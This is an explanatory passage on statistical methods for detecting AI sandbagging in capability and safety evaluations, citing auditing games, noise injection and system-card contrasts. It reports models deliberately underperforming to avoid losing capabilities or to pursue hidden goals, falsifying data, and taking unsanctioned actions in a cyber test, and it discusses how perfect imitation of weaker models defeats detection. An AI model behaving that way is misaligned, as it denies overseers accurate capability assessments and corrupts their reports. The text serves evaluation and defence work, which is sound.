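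Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested this on 196 items from HarmBench, which measures whether models refuse harmful requests. They told models they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. This instruction made the models look safer than they were, so the experiment did not test for hidden ability, but the statistic works the same way. The false-alarm rate was 10%.

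The statistic flagged 90% of runs in which a model changed its behaviour only in its weakest category of harm, and 97% of runs in which it changed only when a trigger phrase appeared. But it flagged 35% of runs in which a model was more cautious on every item. A model that refuses more of everything can look like an ordinary model with stricter standards, and a sandbagger that misses the hardest questions first would look like an ordinary weaker model.

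### Where the reference profile comes from

To know which items an honest weak model should find easy, the evaluator needs results from other models, difficulty ratings from human experts, or both. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected answers from up to 192 models and set their cut-off so that 10% of the 171 models with usable HarmBench results fell below it.

Estimates can be unstable even with that many models. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split the models into two groups, the 25 HarmBench items that best separated strong from weak models in one group kept only 38% of their estimated sharpness in the other. Statistical adjustments raised this to 76%. An evaluator with results from only five or ten earlier models would know much less about which items are informative.

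The reference models also have to resemble the model under test. A specialised model may answer advanced programming questions but miss elementary biology, and a model may be able to answer from memory questions that human experts find hard. If some of the reference models were sandbagging, their errors would make the pattern look normal.

A flag is weak evidence if sandbagging is rare. Suppose 1% of models sandbag, and the test catches 90% of them but also flags 10% of honest models. Then only about 8% of flagged models are sandbagging. The evaluator should treat the flag as a reason to investigate.

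Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used models that followed a prompt, and they warn that models trained to evade detection might be harder to catch. This was true of the imitator that Taylor and colleagues trained.

### Innocent causes of the same patterns

**Position bias.** A model that doesn't know the answers may prefer certain letters. If it always chooses A on a two-option test where A is correct 30% of the time, it scores 30% and will probably fail a 37-item test for below-chance scores. Randomizing the position of the correct answer on each item solves this, because any model that chooses by letter then has an expected score of exactly chance. Evaluators should still not select items by the position of the correct answer. Llama scored 4.3%, well below chance, on questions where the answer was A, but only because it rarely chose A.

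A model can also favour one letter because the prompt is broken. In Cacioli's third study, both Llama models always answered "I" when they received only the formatting instructions and no question. They favoured the same letter under the most elaborate sandbagging instruction. If a software fault removed the questions from an evaluation, the answers could look like sandbagging.

Trick questions have a wrong answer that is more attractive than the right one. A model that believes a common misconception can score far below chance on them without knowing the right answers, and five wrong answers out of five two-option questions are enough to reject guessing. Reordering the options does not prevent this, because the model is choosing by content. The evaluator can check whether earlier models chose the same wrong answers and remove those questions before testing a new model.

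If an item's answer key is wrong, a model that knows the right answer loses the point. This matters most on easy items, where errors should be rare. Suppose 10% of the easy items in the earlier example have wrong keys. The honest model's score on them falls from 95% to about 86%, and the chance that it misses at least two of seven rises from 4% to 27%. An expert should check the key for every easy item the model missed before treating the errors as suspicious.

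**Refusals.** A model that refuses half of a set of four-option questions and guesses on the rest gets about 12.5% right if refusals count as wrong. A test with about 63 items then has an 80% chance of rejecting the hypothesis that the model is guessing, although the model has not hidden any knowledge behind wrong answers. Evaluators should count refusals separately and test only the questions that the model answered. Cacioli's pilot found no below-chance scores, whether it counted refusals as wrong or excluded them.

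### Testing many domains

Evaluators often look for these patterns in several subjects at once, which increases the risk of a false alarm. If a model guesses in 12 subjects and each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46%. At the 20% rate that Binder and Chafetz discuss for clinical use, it would be 93%.

The simplest solution is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the false-alarm rate by the number of tests. With 12 subjects, the rate for each test is 0.42%. If every answer is wrong, the minimum number of items per subject rises from 5 to 8 with two options, from 11 to 20 with four and from 29 to 53 with ten. Detecting a score of 30% on two-option items takes about 73 items per subject instead of 37, or about 880 in total.

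The correction also has to cover different tests on the same answers. An evaluator who checks each of 12 subjects for below-chance scores, favoured answer letters and an unusual difficulty profile has run 36 tests.

Pooling the subjects into one test avoids the correction and works well if the model avoids right answers in every subject, but it works badly if the model sandbags in only one. If the model scores 30% in that subject and 50% in the other 11, its pooled score is 48.3%, and distinguishing that from guessing takes about 5,600 items. An evaluator worried about a particular subject, such as virology, should name it before seeing any answers and test it alone at the full 5% level, which takes only 37 items.

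## Comparing a model with itself

Most of the signs in the last section are suspicious only if the evaluator knows how an honest model of the same ability would answer. Without that knowledge, an evaluator can still give one model the same items under two conditions that should not affect an honest model's score. If the scores differ by more than chance would explain, the lower one understates what the model can do. The comparison cannot detect a model that underperforms equally under both conditions, so the choice of conditions matters as much as the number of items.

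### McNemar's test

The model can get an item right under both conditions, wrong under both, right only under the first (a loss) or right only under the second (a gain). Items with the same result under both conditions don't show whether the model did better or worse under the second, so the test uses only the losses and gains.

Suppose the conditions make no difference, and the model has the same chance p of getting an item right under either one. The chance of a loss is then p × (1 − p), and the chance of a gain is (1 − p) × p. These are equal for any p, so each disagreement is equally likely to be a loss or a gain, and the evaluator doesn't need to know how hard any item is.

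The exact test is a binomial test with a rate of 50%. The psychologist Quinn McNemar published the usual approximation in 1947:

(losses − gains)² / (losses + gains)

The evaluator rejects the null hypothesis at the one-sided 5% level if there are more losses than gains and the statistic is above 2.71. For example, suppose a model answers 120 items twice, with 18 losses and 6 gains. The calculation uses only those 24 items, so the statistic is (18 − 6)² / 24, or 6, and the evaluator rejects. The exact test leads to the same decision, because a fair coin gives 18 or more heads in 24 tosses only 1.1% of the time.

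To plan the test, the evaluator has to guess the share of items on which the two runs will disagree (d) as well as the fall in accuracy (Δ):

n = [ (z_α √d + z_β √(d − Δ²)) / Δ ]²

Suppose accuracy falls from 70% to 60% because 15% of the answers change from right to wrong and 5% change from wrong to right. Then d is 0.20 and Δ is 0.10, and the formula gives [(1.645 × 0.447 + 0.842 × 0.436) / 0.1]², or about 122 items. The exact test needs about 135.

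If the evaluator used different items for each condition, detecting the same fall would take about 278 items per group, or 556 in total. The paired test needs 122 items and 244 answers. It needs fewer because one of two separate samples may happen to be harder, and pairing removes that source of variation.

The benefit depends on how consistently the model answers. The table shows the number of items for a ten-point fall.

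| Lost | Gained | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 60 |
| 15% | 5% | 122 |
| 20% | 10% | 184 |
| 28% | 18% | 283 |

In the last row, a model's result on an item under one condition is unrelated to its result under the other, so pairing does not reduce the number of items needed per group. The evaluator can reduce the noise by averaging several attempts at each item, then test whether the average difference between conditions is zero.

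Taylor and colleagues used McNemar's test in their rule for what counts as a sandbagger. The rule's minimum gap, ten points on 100 items, passes a one-sided exact test at the 5% level only if the two runs differ on 30 items or fewer. If they differ on 32, with 21 changes in one direction and 11 in the other, the p-value is 5.5%.

### Betting on disagreements

The sequential version is an e-process in which the evaluator bets on each disagreement. Under the null hypothesis, losses and gains are equally likely. If the evaluator expects three losses for every gain, as in the example, each loss multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and each gain halves it. Items on which the runs agree leave it unchanged.

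With those rates, each disagreement adds an average of 0.75 × ln(1.5) + 0.25 × ln(0.5) = 0.131 to the logarithm of the wealth, so reaching 20 takes about 23 disagreements. Since one item in five produces a disagreement, the test needs an average of about 115 pairs if we ignore overshoot past 20, and an average of at most about 130 if we include it. The 18 losses and 6 gains above would bring the bettor's wealth to 23, just above the 20 needed to reject.

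The evaluator should run each item under both conditions before moving to the next, in separate conversations so that the model can't see its earlier answer.

Richter, He and colleagues (2024) developed a more general test of this kind in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*. It is meant for a regulator who certifies a model and later wants to know whether the deployed version still behaves the same way. The auditor sends each prompt to both versions and scores the two responses between 0 and 1, for toxicity for example. A small neural network, trained on the earlier results, turns each score into a number, and the auditor multiplies the wealth by 1 plus the difference between the two numbers. When responses are scored only as right or wrong, this is a bet on the prompts where the two scores differ. An evaluator looking for sandbagging can use the same test to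 compare one model under two conditions.

Richter and colleagues tested the method on three open models and ten versions of each that they had retrained to be less safe. For Llama-3-8B, the test detected even the versions closest to the original in almost 80% of runs of up to 2,000 samples, and it needed fewer samples to detect larger changes. When both sets of responses came from the same model, it raised false alarms in under 5% of runs.

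The test also has a tolerance setting for ignoring changes too small to matter. The setting divides the wealth by a fixed amount after every pair, which is crude for right-or-wrong answers. In the example, the bets add only 0.026 per pair to the log of the wealth, so a tolerance of three points would make the wealth shrink on average even though the real fall is ten points. To show that a fall exceeds some margin, it is better to bet directly on the average difference, using the method described earlier for scores between two limits. Showing that the ten-point fall exceeds five points would then take about 450 pairs.

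### Changing the incentives

In the simplest comparison, the evaluator asks the model the same questions with and without giving it a reason to do badly, such as a note saying that developers will restrict any model that scores well. An honest model should do equally well both times. If the score falls when the reason is present, the added reason caused the drop, and the model can do better than its lower score suggests.

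*Ablations for "Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming"* reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse on multiplication questions when it believed a high score would lead developers to remove its mathematical knowledge. It did so even when the researchers had given it no goal to protect. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports that GPT-5 sandbagged to avoid losing capabilities that would help it achieve a long-term goal.

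*Propensities Please* compares how often Kimi K2.6, a large open model, sandbagged with and without a note about what a test measured. The researchers instructed the model to pursue a hidden goal and gave it ordinary data-analysis questions. In one condition, they added a note saying that the questions measured a dangerous capability and that a high score would count as a sign that the model could sabotage research. The model sandbagged on 43% of questions with the note and on none without it.

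If the model would otherwise have got each of those questions right, 15 paired questions would be enough to detect the difference with 80% power. Five losses and no gains are enough to reject the hypothesis of no difference, because a fair coin lands heads five times in a row only 3.1% of the time.

The model had doubted the note in about half of its answers. The researchers then trained it on invented documents that supported the note's account of the evaluation, and the sandbagging rate rose from 43% to 96%. The rate stayed at zero for the plain questions, which suggests that the training did not simply make the model worse. The original rate therefore depended on both how far the model believed the note and how willing it was to sandbag. A model that doesn't believe the incentive at all may show no difference, so *Propensities Please* treats a null result as inconclusive.

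A model can also misunderstand the incentive. Forkast, a news site, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol was completely wrong about what one of Apollo Research's sandbagging tests measured in roughly 70% of the samples where it tried to game the test. Such a model's score might move in either direction, so a two-sided test is safer if the evaluator isn't sure how the model will interpret the note.

A real difference can have causes other than sandbagging. *Model organisms of sandbagging in the wild* reports that a model gave less detailed advice about antidepressants to a user stressed about robbing a bank than to one stressed about an exam, though the individual statements were no less accurate. The effects were small and inconsistent, and a model could reasonably say less to a self-described bank robber. A note about consequences can also distract the model, make it refuse, or lead it to infer that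 the user wants a low score.

A good control condition differs from the test condition as little as possible. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) put a developer's note in both conditions. One note said the model would not be deployed if it did too well on a maths test, and the other said it would not be deployed if it did badly. Both notes mention deployment and a threshold, so a difference in scores is more likely to come from the incentive.

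An evaluator can also compare a model's performance on test questions with its performance on the same questions reworded to look like casual conversation. Rewording can change the difficulty, though, so the evaluator needs evidence that honest models do equally well on both versions.

### Contrasts in the 2026 system cards

GPT-6 Astra's WMDP score fell 16 points when OpenAI told it to sandbag, the clearest numerical contrast in a recent system card. The model was following an instruction rather than responding to an incentive, so the result is mainly useful as a positive control, showing that the comparison can detect sandbagging.

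OpenAI counts a question as sandbagged if the model was right in the control condition and wrong under the instruction, which is a loss in McNemar's terms. But a model whose answers vary from run to run loses some questions by chance. The number of gains, where the model was wrong in the control condition and right under the instruction, gives a rough estimate of the number of chance losses. If the model had gained 5% of the questions, it must have lost about 21%, and perhaps a quarter of those losses would be noise. At those rates, a paired test would need only about 61 questions to detect the fall.

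Apollo Research also ran a contrast on GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI's card, although it measured falsified data rather than low scores. In a simulated research task, the model falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, and in none of 20,000 runs whose prompt explained the harm inaccurate data would cause. If the explanation made no difference, all 17 cases would fall in the 10,000 runs without it about one time in 129 million.

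The number of runs was essential because, at a rate of 17 in 10,000, a test of 100 runs would have only a 16% chance of producing even one case. The model mentioned in its reasoning that it was being tested in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at a higher one. Partly for this reason, Apollo did not consider the model's low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about its alignment.

For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic instead had a model read a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability evaluations and look for sandbagging or refusals, according to *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment*, which quotes the card. This can catch sandbagging that is visible in the transcripts, but it can't show whether the model would have scored higher under different incentives, because there is no second condition to compare against.

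### Training on a correct demonstration

An evaluator can also train the model on one correct solution and test it again, instead of changing the prompt. One example should teach an honest model little. If the tested model's score rises sharply, the ability was easy to elicit, but the evaluator still has to work out why the model wasn't using it.

Taylor and colleagues tested this in the auditing games. For the final game, a red team of three or four people prepared five models, two sandbaggers and three honest. A blue team of about the same size had to identify the sandbaggers from tests of reasoning, coding, computer security, graduate-level science and noughts and crosses. To win, it had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to each sandbagger and at most 50% to each honest model, and give understandable evidence for its accusations.

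In a practice game with five simpler models, the blue team had caught one of two sandbaggers and accused none of the honest models. The final game was much harder. In the first phase, the team could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity, but could not train the models. It classified one of the five models correctly. In the second phase, when it could also train them, it classified two correctly.

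These results show that the blue team could not reliably identify sandbaggers. Taylor and colleagues describe them as worse than chance, but five models are too few to show that. Tossing a coin for each model would give one or fewer correct answers 19% of the time, and two or fewer half the time.

Prompting was particularly misleading because some prompts raised honest models' scores as much as the sandbaggers', and the blue team never found a principled way to tell the two kinds of improvement apart. The team also had so many combinations of model, task and prompt to try that it struggled to run each often enough for a reliable comparison.

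Training on a single demonstration worked better. The team took one transcript of a stronger model solving a task, trained the model being tested on it repeatedly, and kept the version that improved most. This revealed one sandbagger and helped clear one of the honest models. The team ran out of time to try it on the second sandbagger's weak task, but when the researchers did so after the game, the model's accuracy rose by about 35 points.

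That increase was larger than the ability the model had been hiding, since the password that unlocked its full performance raised its score by only 13 points. The demonstration must also have improved the model's skill or its use of the tools, so improvement after training is a poor measure of how much a model was sandbagging.

Honest models improved too. One gained ten points on the science questions, and the blue team continued to accuse it of sandbagging. Another, which the team knew to be honest, gained ten points on one set of reasoning tasks. In noughts and crosses, most models reached nearly 100% because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by repeating the demonstrated moves. An evaluator should make sure the demonstration doesn't reveal the test answers.

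Keeping the best of several trained versions also favours versions that scored well by luck. The evaluator can avoid this by choosing the version on one set of items and measuring its improvement on another.

Suppose the evaluator allows for a ten-point gain in an honest model and wants to show that the second sandbagger's 35-point gain is larger. If the sandbagger newly answers 37% of the items correctly and newly misses 2%, about 27 items are enough for 80% power. The ten-point allowance is a bigger problem than the number of items, because it is based on only a handful of honest models and another honest model might gain 20 points.

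The demonstration works only if it comes from the right task. Training on a science question raised the first sandbagger's score by 17 points on the security tasks and 41 points on noughts and crosses. The second sandbagger did no better on the security tasks after training on reasoning or coding. Training both models not to refuse harmful requests, which had worked in earlier studies, did not raise their scores on any task.

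The quality of the supervision also affects how much of a model's true ability training recovers. In experiments described in The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations*, replacing the supervisor with a very weak one reduced this share from 88% to 36% on maths questions and from 99% to 60% on science questions. This is a problem for evaluations at the edge of human ability, where nobody may be able to supply a correct solution.

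Taylor and colleagues recommend training mainly as a way to remove sandbagging. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can do something dangerous can use the score after training, no matter whether the model was hiding the ability, misunderstood the format or learned something from the example. To show that the model was sandbagging, the evaluator has to rule out the other two explanations.

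### Adding noise to the weights

The third contrast needs no demonstrations. It compares a model with a copy whose weights, the numbers learned in training, have been changed at random. These changes should make an honest model worse. If the model is sandbagging, a little noise might disrupt whatever makes it underperform before it damages the underlying ability, so the score could rise.

Tice and colleagues tested each model at 100 levels of noise, with five random sets of changes at each level. They divided the best score by the score without noise to get an "improvement ratio". A ratio of 1 means noise never raised the score. Some of the sandbagging models had been told to underperform, some had been trained to underperform unless they received a password, and some had read the developer's note about deployment.

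| Model and test | Reason for sandbagging | Ratio when honest | Ratio when sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium, school science | Instruction | 1.03 | 10.3 |
| DeepSeek Math 7B, school maths | Password | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| Mistral-7B, WMDP | Instruction | 1.05 | 2.5 |
| Mistral Large, school maths | Developer's note | 1.08 | 1.5 |
| Phi-3-small, WMDP | Instruction | 1.03 | 1.20 |
| Llama-3-8B, WMDP | Instruction | 1.07 | 1.18 |

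Noise helped the sandbagging version more in every comparison, though the difference was small in the last two rows. A simple classifier that used only the ratio averaged 96.2% accuracy on models left out of its training data, and it was least accurate on Phi-3-small.

One weakness of the improvement ratio as evidence is that it uses the best of about 500 noisy scores, which is usually higher than the original score by luck. If the scores varied independently around the original with a standard deviation of two points, the best of 500 would average about six points above it.

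Very low starting scores also inflate the ratio. A ratio of 10.3 is possible only if the original score was below 10%. Guessing on four-option questions gives 25%, so noise that scrambled the answers could have produced part of that increase without recovering any knowledge. An honest model that already scores 95% cannot have a ratio above about 1.05. The honest versions in these experiments generally started with much higher scores than the sandbagging ones, so the comparison does not show how noise would affect an honest but weak model.

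Mistral Large is the most interesting case because nobody had instructed it to underperform. It got 20 of 30 maths problems right after reading the note, and two of the noisy versions got all 30. For a single noisy version chosen in advance, ten gains and no losses would have a p-value of about 0.1%. A Bonferroni correction for choosing the best of 500 versions would raise that to 49%. This correction is too strict, because neighbouring noise levels give related results and two versions reached 100%. Testing on a fresh set of problems would have shown whether the improvement was real. An evaluator can choose the noise level on half of the items and run McNemar's test on the other half.

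Taylor and colleagues tried a similar method on their own models after the game and found a much weaker effect. The average ratio was 1.094 on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where it wasn't. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.018), but the groups overlapped so much that, assuming normal distributions, a randomly chosen sandbagging case would have a higher ratio than a randomly chosen non-sandbagging case only about two times in three. The team had typically seen ratios of about 2 in models that were merely following an instruction to sandbag.

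Tice and colleagues acknowledge that they had only one case of a model sandbagging without being instructed or specially trained to, and that noise may damage harder skills, such as software engineering, before it disrupts the sandbagging. If a model's score rises when noise is added, that is good evidence that the original score was too low, provided the rise repeats on new items and the final score is well above chance. If the score doesn't rise, that is much weaker evidence that the model was doing its best.

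### Counting models instead of items

A paired test on 122 items can show that one model's score changed, but not how reliably the method separates sandbaggers from honest models in general. To measure that, researchers need many models that they already know to be sandbagging or honest. Each model counts as one observation, however many items it answers.

If a method catches all five of the known sandbaggers it is tested on, that supports only the claim that its detection rate is above 55%. This is the same bound as for a run of answers without an error, but it counts models instead of items.

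| Known sandbaggers, all caught | Detection rate is above (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 22% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |

Measuring the false-alarm rate requires a separate set of honest models. If the method flags none of three honest models, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 63%. Showing that the rate is below 5% requires testing 59 honest models with none flagged.

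Training on a single demonstration raised the performance of both sandbaggers in the final auditing game, the case shown in the first row of the table. Even that row is too favorable, because the calculation assumes that the models are independent draws from the kind the evaluator is worried about. Taylor and colleagues made both sandbaggers from the same original model, Llama-3.3-70B, and say that ten models across the two games are too few for any statistical guarantee. Tice and colleagues' 96.2% comes from repeated experiments on eight models, several of them from the same family. Eight successes out of eight would show only that the detection rate is above 69%.

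Researchers can easily build more test models by retraining one original in many ways, but these models are related, like questions about the same passage, so they add less information than the same number of independent models would. Several original models, each with sandbagging and honest versions, would provide better evidence. Even then, a method that works on a fixed set of models may not work on a model that adapts to it.

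## What a clean result on few items says about safety

A clean result is an evaluation in which the feared behaviour or success never occurred. Suppose a model attempts 299 dangerous tasks once each and fails them all. Developers could cite these failures as evidence for any of the claims in the table, but each claim also depends on an assumption that the failures alone do not establish.

| Claim | Premise it adds |
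|---|---|
| The success rate is below 1% under test conditions | The tasks are independent random draws, and the scoring catches every success |
| The rate is below 1% in use | Real use presents the same mix of tasks, and the model behaves as it did in the test |
| The model succeeds less than 1% of the time under the best elicitation tried | The model did its best under at least one of the methods tried |
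| The model lacks the ability | No untried method would bring the ability out |

Testing more tasks of the same kind would lower the 1% figure but would not make the other premises more likely to be true. A model with a low success rate still has some ability. At a rate of 1%, someone who can make 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

### The rate under test conditions

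Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the logic of the rule of three to red-team evaluations, in which testers try to provoke harmful outputs. Ruling out a harm rate of 1% at the 5% level takes 299 clean trials, and ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995. A clean result on StrongREJECT, a benchmark with 313 prompts, can therefore rule out a rate of 1%. But a model that produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts would get a clean result 73.1% of the time. That model would produce about 1,000 harmful outputs over a million uses.

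Kaur examined eight widely used test suites. Seven have enough prompts to rule out 1%, and none has enough to rule out 0.1%.

A clean result can also help an evaluator choose between two specific rates, one unacceptable (p₁) and one acceptable (p₀). After n clean trials, the odds in favour of the unacceptable rate shrink by this factor:

[(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]^n

If an unsafe model fails 1% of trials and a safe one fails 0.5%, 299 clean trials divide the odds that the model is unsafe by about 4.5. Dividing them by ten takes 458 clean trials, and dividing them by 100 takes 915. Kaur derives the required factor from how bad each kind of error would be. A regulator who starts with even odds, and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, needs a factor of 100. If the failure rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, a factor of 100 takes 9,204 clean trials.

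Kaur uses these figures to argue against dismissing small benchmarks altogether. When 520 prompts are used to compare harmful-output rates of 1% and 0.5%, a clean result divides the odds of the higher rate against the lower by almost 14, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. Even one harmful output would favour the lower rate, because about five would be expected at a rate of 1%. When the rates compared are 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean result divides the odds by only 1.3.

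### When the trials are related

These numbers apply only if the trials are independent. Suppose a benchmark has 300 prompts, ten from each of 30 templates, and the model's overall harm rate is 1%. If each template has its own harm rate, failures cluster in a few templates, and a small benchmark can easily miss all of them. The table uses a beta-binomial model, which Kaur recommends for clustered prompts.

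| Correlation within a template | Chance of a clean result on 300 prompts | Prompts needed to reduce it to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 299 |
| 0.1 | 12% | 430 |
| 0.5 | 41% | 1,030 |
| 1 | 74% | 2,990 |

The design effect gives a rougher answer. At a correlation of 0.1 it is 1.9, so the 300 prompts count as about 158 independent ones. Putting 158 into the formula for independent trials gives a 20% chance of a clean result. Kaur warns that this substitution is only an approximation, but by both methods the claim of "below 1%" fails more than 5% of the time.

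The sample is even smaller when red-teamers adapt their attacks. If an expert sends 100 prompts and bases each on the reply to the last, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial would need a fresh start with a different operator or random seed.

### Discrimination matters more than attack success

A single campaign can still provide strong evidence. Suppose it would succeed against an unsafe model 90% of the time and against a safe one 10% of the time. If it fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine (0.9/0.1). With a fixed set of prompts, the same reduction would require about 4,400 clean results if the harm rate is 0.1% for an unsafe model and 0.05% for a safe one.

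Now suppose the campaign still succeeds against unsafe models 90% of the time, but also succeeds against safe ones 85% of the time. A failed attack then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by only 1.5. If the campaign succeeds equally often against both, a failure provides no evidence. Kaur therefore argues that evaluators should judge a method by how well it distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones, not by its attack success rate alone. The percentages are illustrative; Kaur did not measure them for any real method.

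To estimate the first percentage, an evaluator needs a positive control, which is a model known to have the ability. Estimating the second requires models known to be safe, which are harder to find. The positive control is misleading if the tested model is sandbagging. Suppose a campaign brings out the ability in 90% of attempts on a cooperative control model but only 30% on a sandbagging one. If it fails 90% of the time on safe models, a failure divides the odds that the tested model is a sandbagging threat by 1.3 (0.9/0.7), not by nine (0.9/0.1).

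### The rate in use

A clean result on one set of inputs places no limit on the harm rate for another set without an assumption linking the two. A model's failures could all come from a type of request that makes up most real use but almost never appears in the test.

Kaur compared two benchmarks of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries. On one measure of text similarity, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 with one another and 0.057 with the real queries, so the benchmarks do not resemble ordinary use. They may still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

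Knowing the mix of real inputs can help more than a larger sample. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) describes a simple safety monitor that can fail only on inputs of 50 or more, which make up 0.57% of real inputs. Even without testing, its failure rate therefore cannot exceed 0.57%. A random sample of 299 inputs would miss that range entirely about 18% of the time, while testing only within the range makes each trial about 176 times as informative. Ray and Thakkar find such boundaries by analysing a program's code, but evaluators of language models rarely know where the boundaries are.

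The conditions of a test can also change the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in which Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. If the runs were independent, the 95% Wilson interval for the rate is 11% to 35%. That interval applies to a hacking challenge with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. Neither this result nor a clean one under the same conditions would give the rate in ordinary use.

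Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The improvement could come from better training, in which case it might carry over to real use, or from awareness of being tested, in which case it would not. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) raises a similar doubt about alignment benchmarks generally, because it is hard to tell whether training simply taught models to do well on them.

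### One attempt or a campaign

Even if a model's success rate is the same in use as in testing, the model may get many attempts in use. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines how much evaluators can infer about a long campaign from a clean result. It considers tasks in which an agent has to pass milestones in order. Because complete successes are rare, evaluators often test each milestone separately, starting the agent from a prepared state.

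In a 2024 evaluation by Phuong and colleagues, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each tried four milestones ten times apiece and failed all 40 attempts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues used this result as an example, asking how many attempts at individual milestones an agent with this record could make in deployment before the evaluator could no longer claim, with 97.5% confidence, that its chance of completing the task was at most 1%.

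The agent needs four successes in a row if every failure sends it back to the start, but only four in total if it keeps each milestone it passes.

Suppose the agent has the same success rate at every milestone. Forty failures rule out a rate above 8.8%, because the chance of forty straight failures at that rate is (1 − 0.088)^40, or about 2.5%. At 8.8%, the chance of four successes in a row is 0.088⁴, or about 0.006%. In a campaign of B attempts, such a run can end at B − 3 different points, so the chance of completing the task is at most (B − 3) × 0.006%. This bound stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that the bound also covers unequal success rates, and a computer-assisted proof extends it to 185 attempts.

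If the agent keeps its progress, its chance of succeeding at least four times is about 0.8% in 10 attempts and 1.2% in 11. The same 40 failures therefore support a limit of only 10 attempts.

The gap widens for longer campaigns. To show that an agent has at most a 0.01% chance of completing a four-milestone task in a million attempts, an evaluator needs about 1,200 clean results if failure erases all progress, and about 16 million if it erases none. Real tasks often fall between these extremes, since a stolen password or saved file can survive a failed attempt. An evaluator who cannot show that failures erase progress should use the smaller limit on attempts.

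Both limits depend on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption. The agent's chance of passing the next milestone must be no higher than it was from the prepared state in the test, whatever has happened so far in the campaign. This assumption fails if the agent learns from its mistakes, and the test does not check whether it holds.

A shared cause can also invalidate the bound. Suppose that in 8.8% of campaigns all of the agent's attempts succeed, and in the rest they all fail. If every test attempt comes from a fresh campaign, each milestone still has a success rate of 8.8%. But within a single campaign, the agent completes all four milestones in four attempts 8.8% of the time, not 0.006%. The assumption behind the bound fails completely if a model deliberately fails in tests but makes a real effort in use.

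### How far a clean result lowers the probability of sandbagging

An evaluator can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a pass should reduce the suspicion of sandbagging. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model is sandbagging, and the test has 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 are sandbagging and 20 of them pass. Of the 900 honest models, 855 pass. So 20 of the 875 models that pass are sandbagging, and a pass lowers the probability of sandbagging from 10% to about 2.3%.

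If every sandbagger imitates a weaker honest model perfectly, the power is also 5%, so 95 of the 100 sandbaggers pass and the probability stays at 10% (95/950).

In practice, the evaluator doesn't know whether a sandbagging model would be able to imitate a weaker one perfectly. Call the probability that it would h. A pass multiplies the odds of sandbagging by:

h + (1 − h) × (1 − power) / (1 − false-alarm rate)

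Adding items can raise the test's power against imperfect imitators until the second term is almost zero, but it does not change h. A pass therefore cannot reduce the odds of sandbagging by more than a factor of 1/h, however many items the test has.

| Chance that a sandbagger imitates perfectly | Probability of sandbagging after a pass, 80% power | After a pass, unlimited items |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.3% | close to 0% |
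| 10% | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| 20% | 3.9% | 2.2% |
| 50% | 6.3% | 5.3% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

An evaluator who is unsure about h should use its average value. If every value from 0% to 100% seems equally likely, the average is 50%, and a clean result leaves a 5.3% probability of sandbagging even with unlimited items. The smallest test with 80% power lowers the probability to 6.3%, so adding more items can reduce it by only about one more percentage point.

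Repeating the test in other subjects does not remove the limit if the model uses the same strategy throughout. Kaur makes the related point that if a model recognises a test and then follows a single policy, results from all the different sources can reveal no more about the model than that policy does.

A different elicitation method can do better because it may expose models that imitate perfectly when they only answer questions. Suppose training the model on correct solutions exposes 80% of these imitators and raises a false alarm for 5% of honest models. A pass would reduce the 5.3% probability to about 1.2%. But the 80% is a rate across models, so evaluators have to measure it on known sandbaggers. If the method exposed all five sandbaggers tested, its detection rate could still be as low as 55%, and a pass would reduce the probability only to 2.6%.

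### Inability arguments in safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Many safety cases for AI include an inability argument, which is the claim that the model could not cause a certain harm even if it tried. Clean results on dangerous-capability tests are the usual evidence for this claim.

The best defence of small tests combines a large effect with training that elicits the model's full ability. If a model is doing its best, nine failures in a row are enough to rule out a 30% success rate at the 5% level. The difficulty is making sure it does its best. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) proposes training the model on correct question-and-answer pairs before testing it. In reinforcement learning, a model can avoid improving by never trying the successful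 strategy, but here the training data supplies the right answers. The paper found no evidence that models could keep sandbagging through such training, but it treats the claim that they cannot as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

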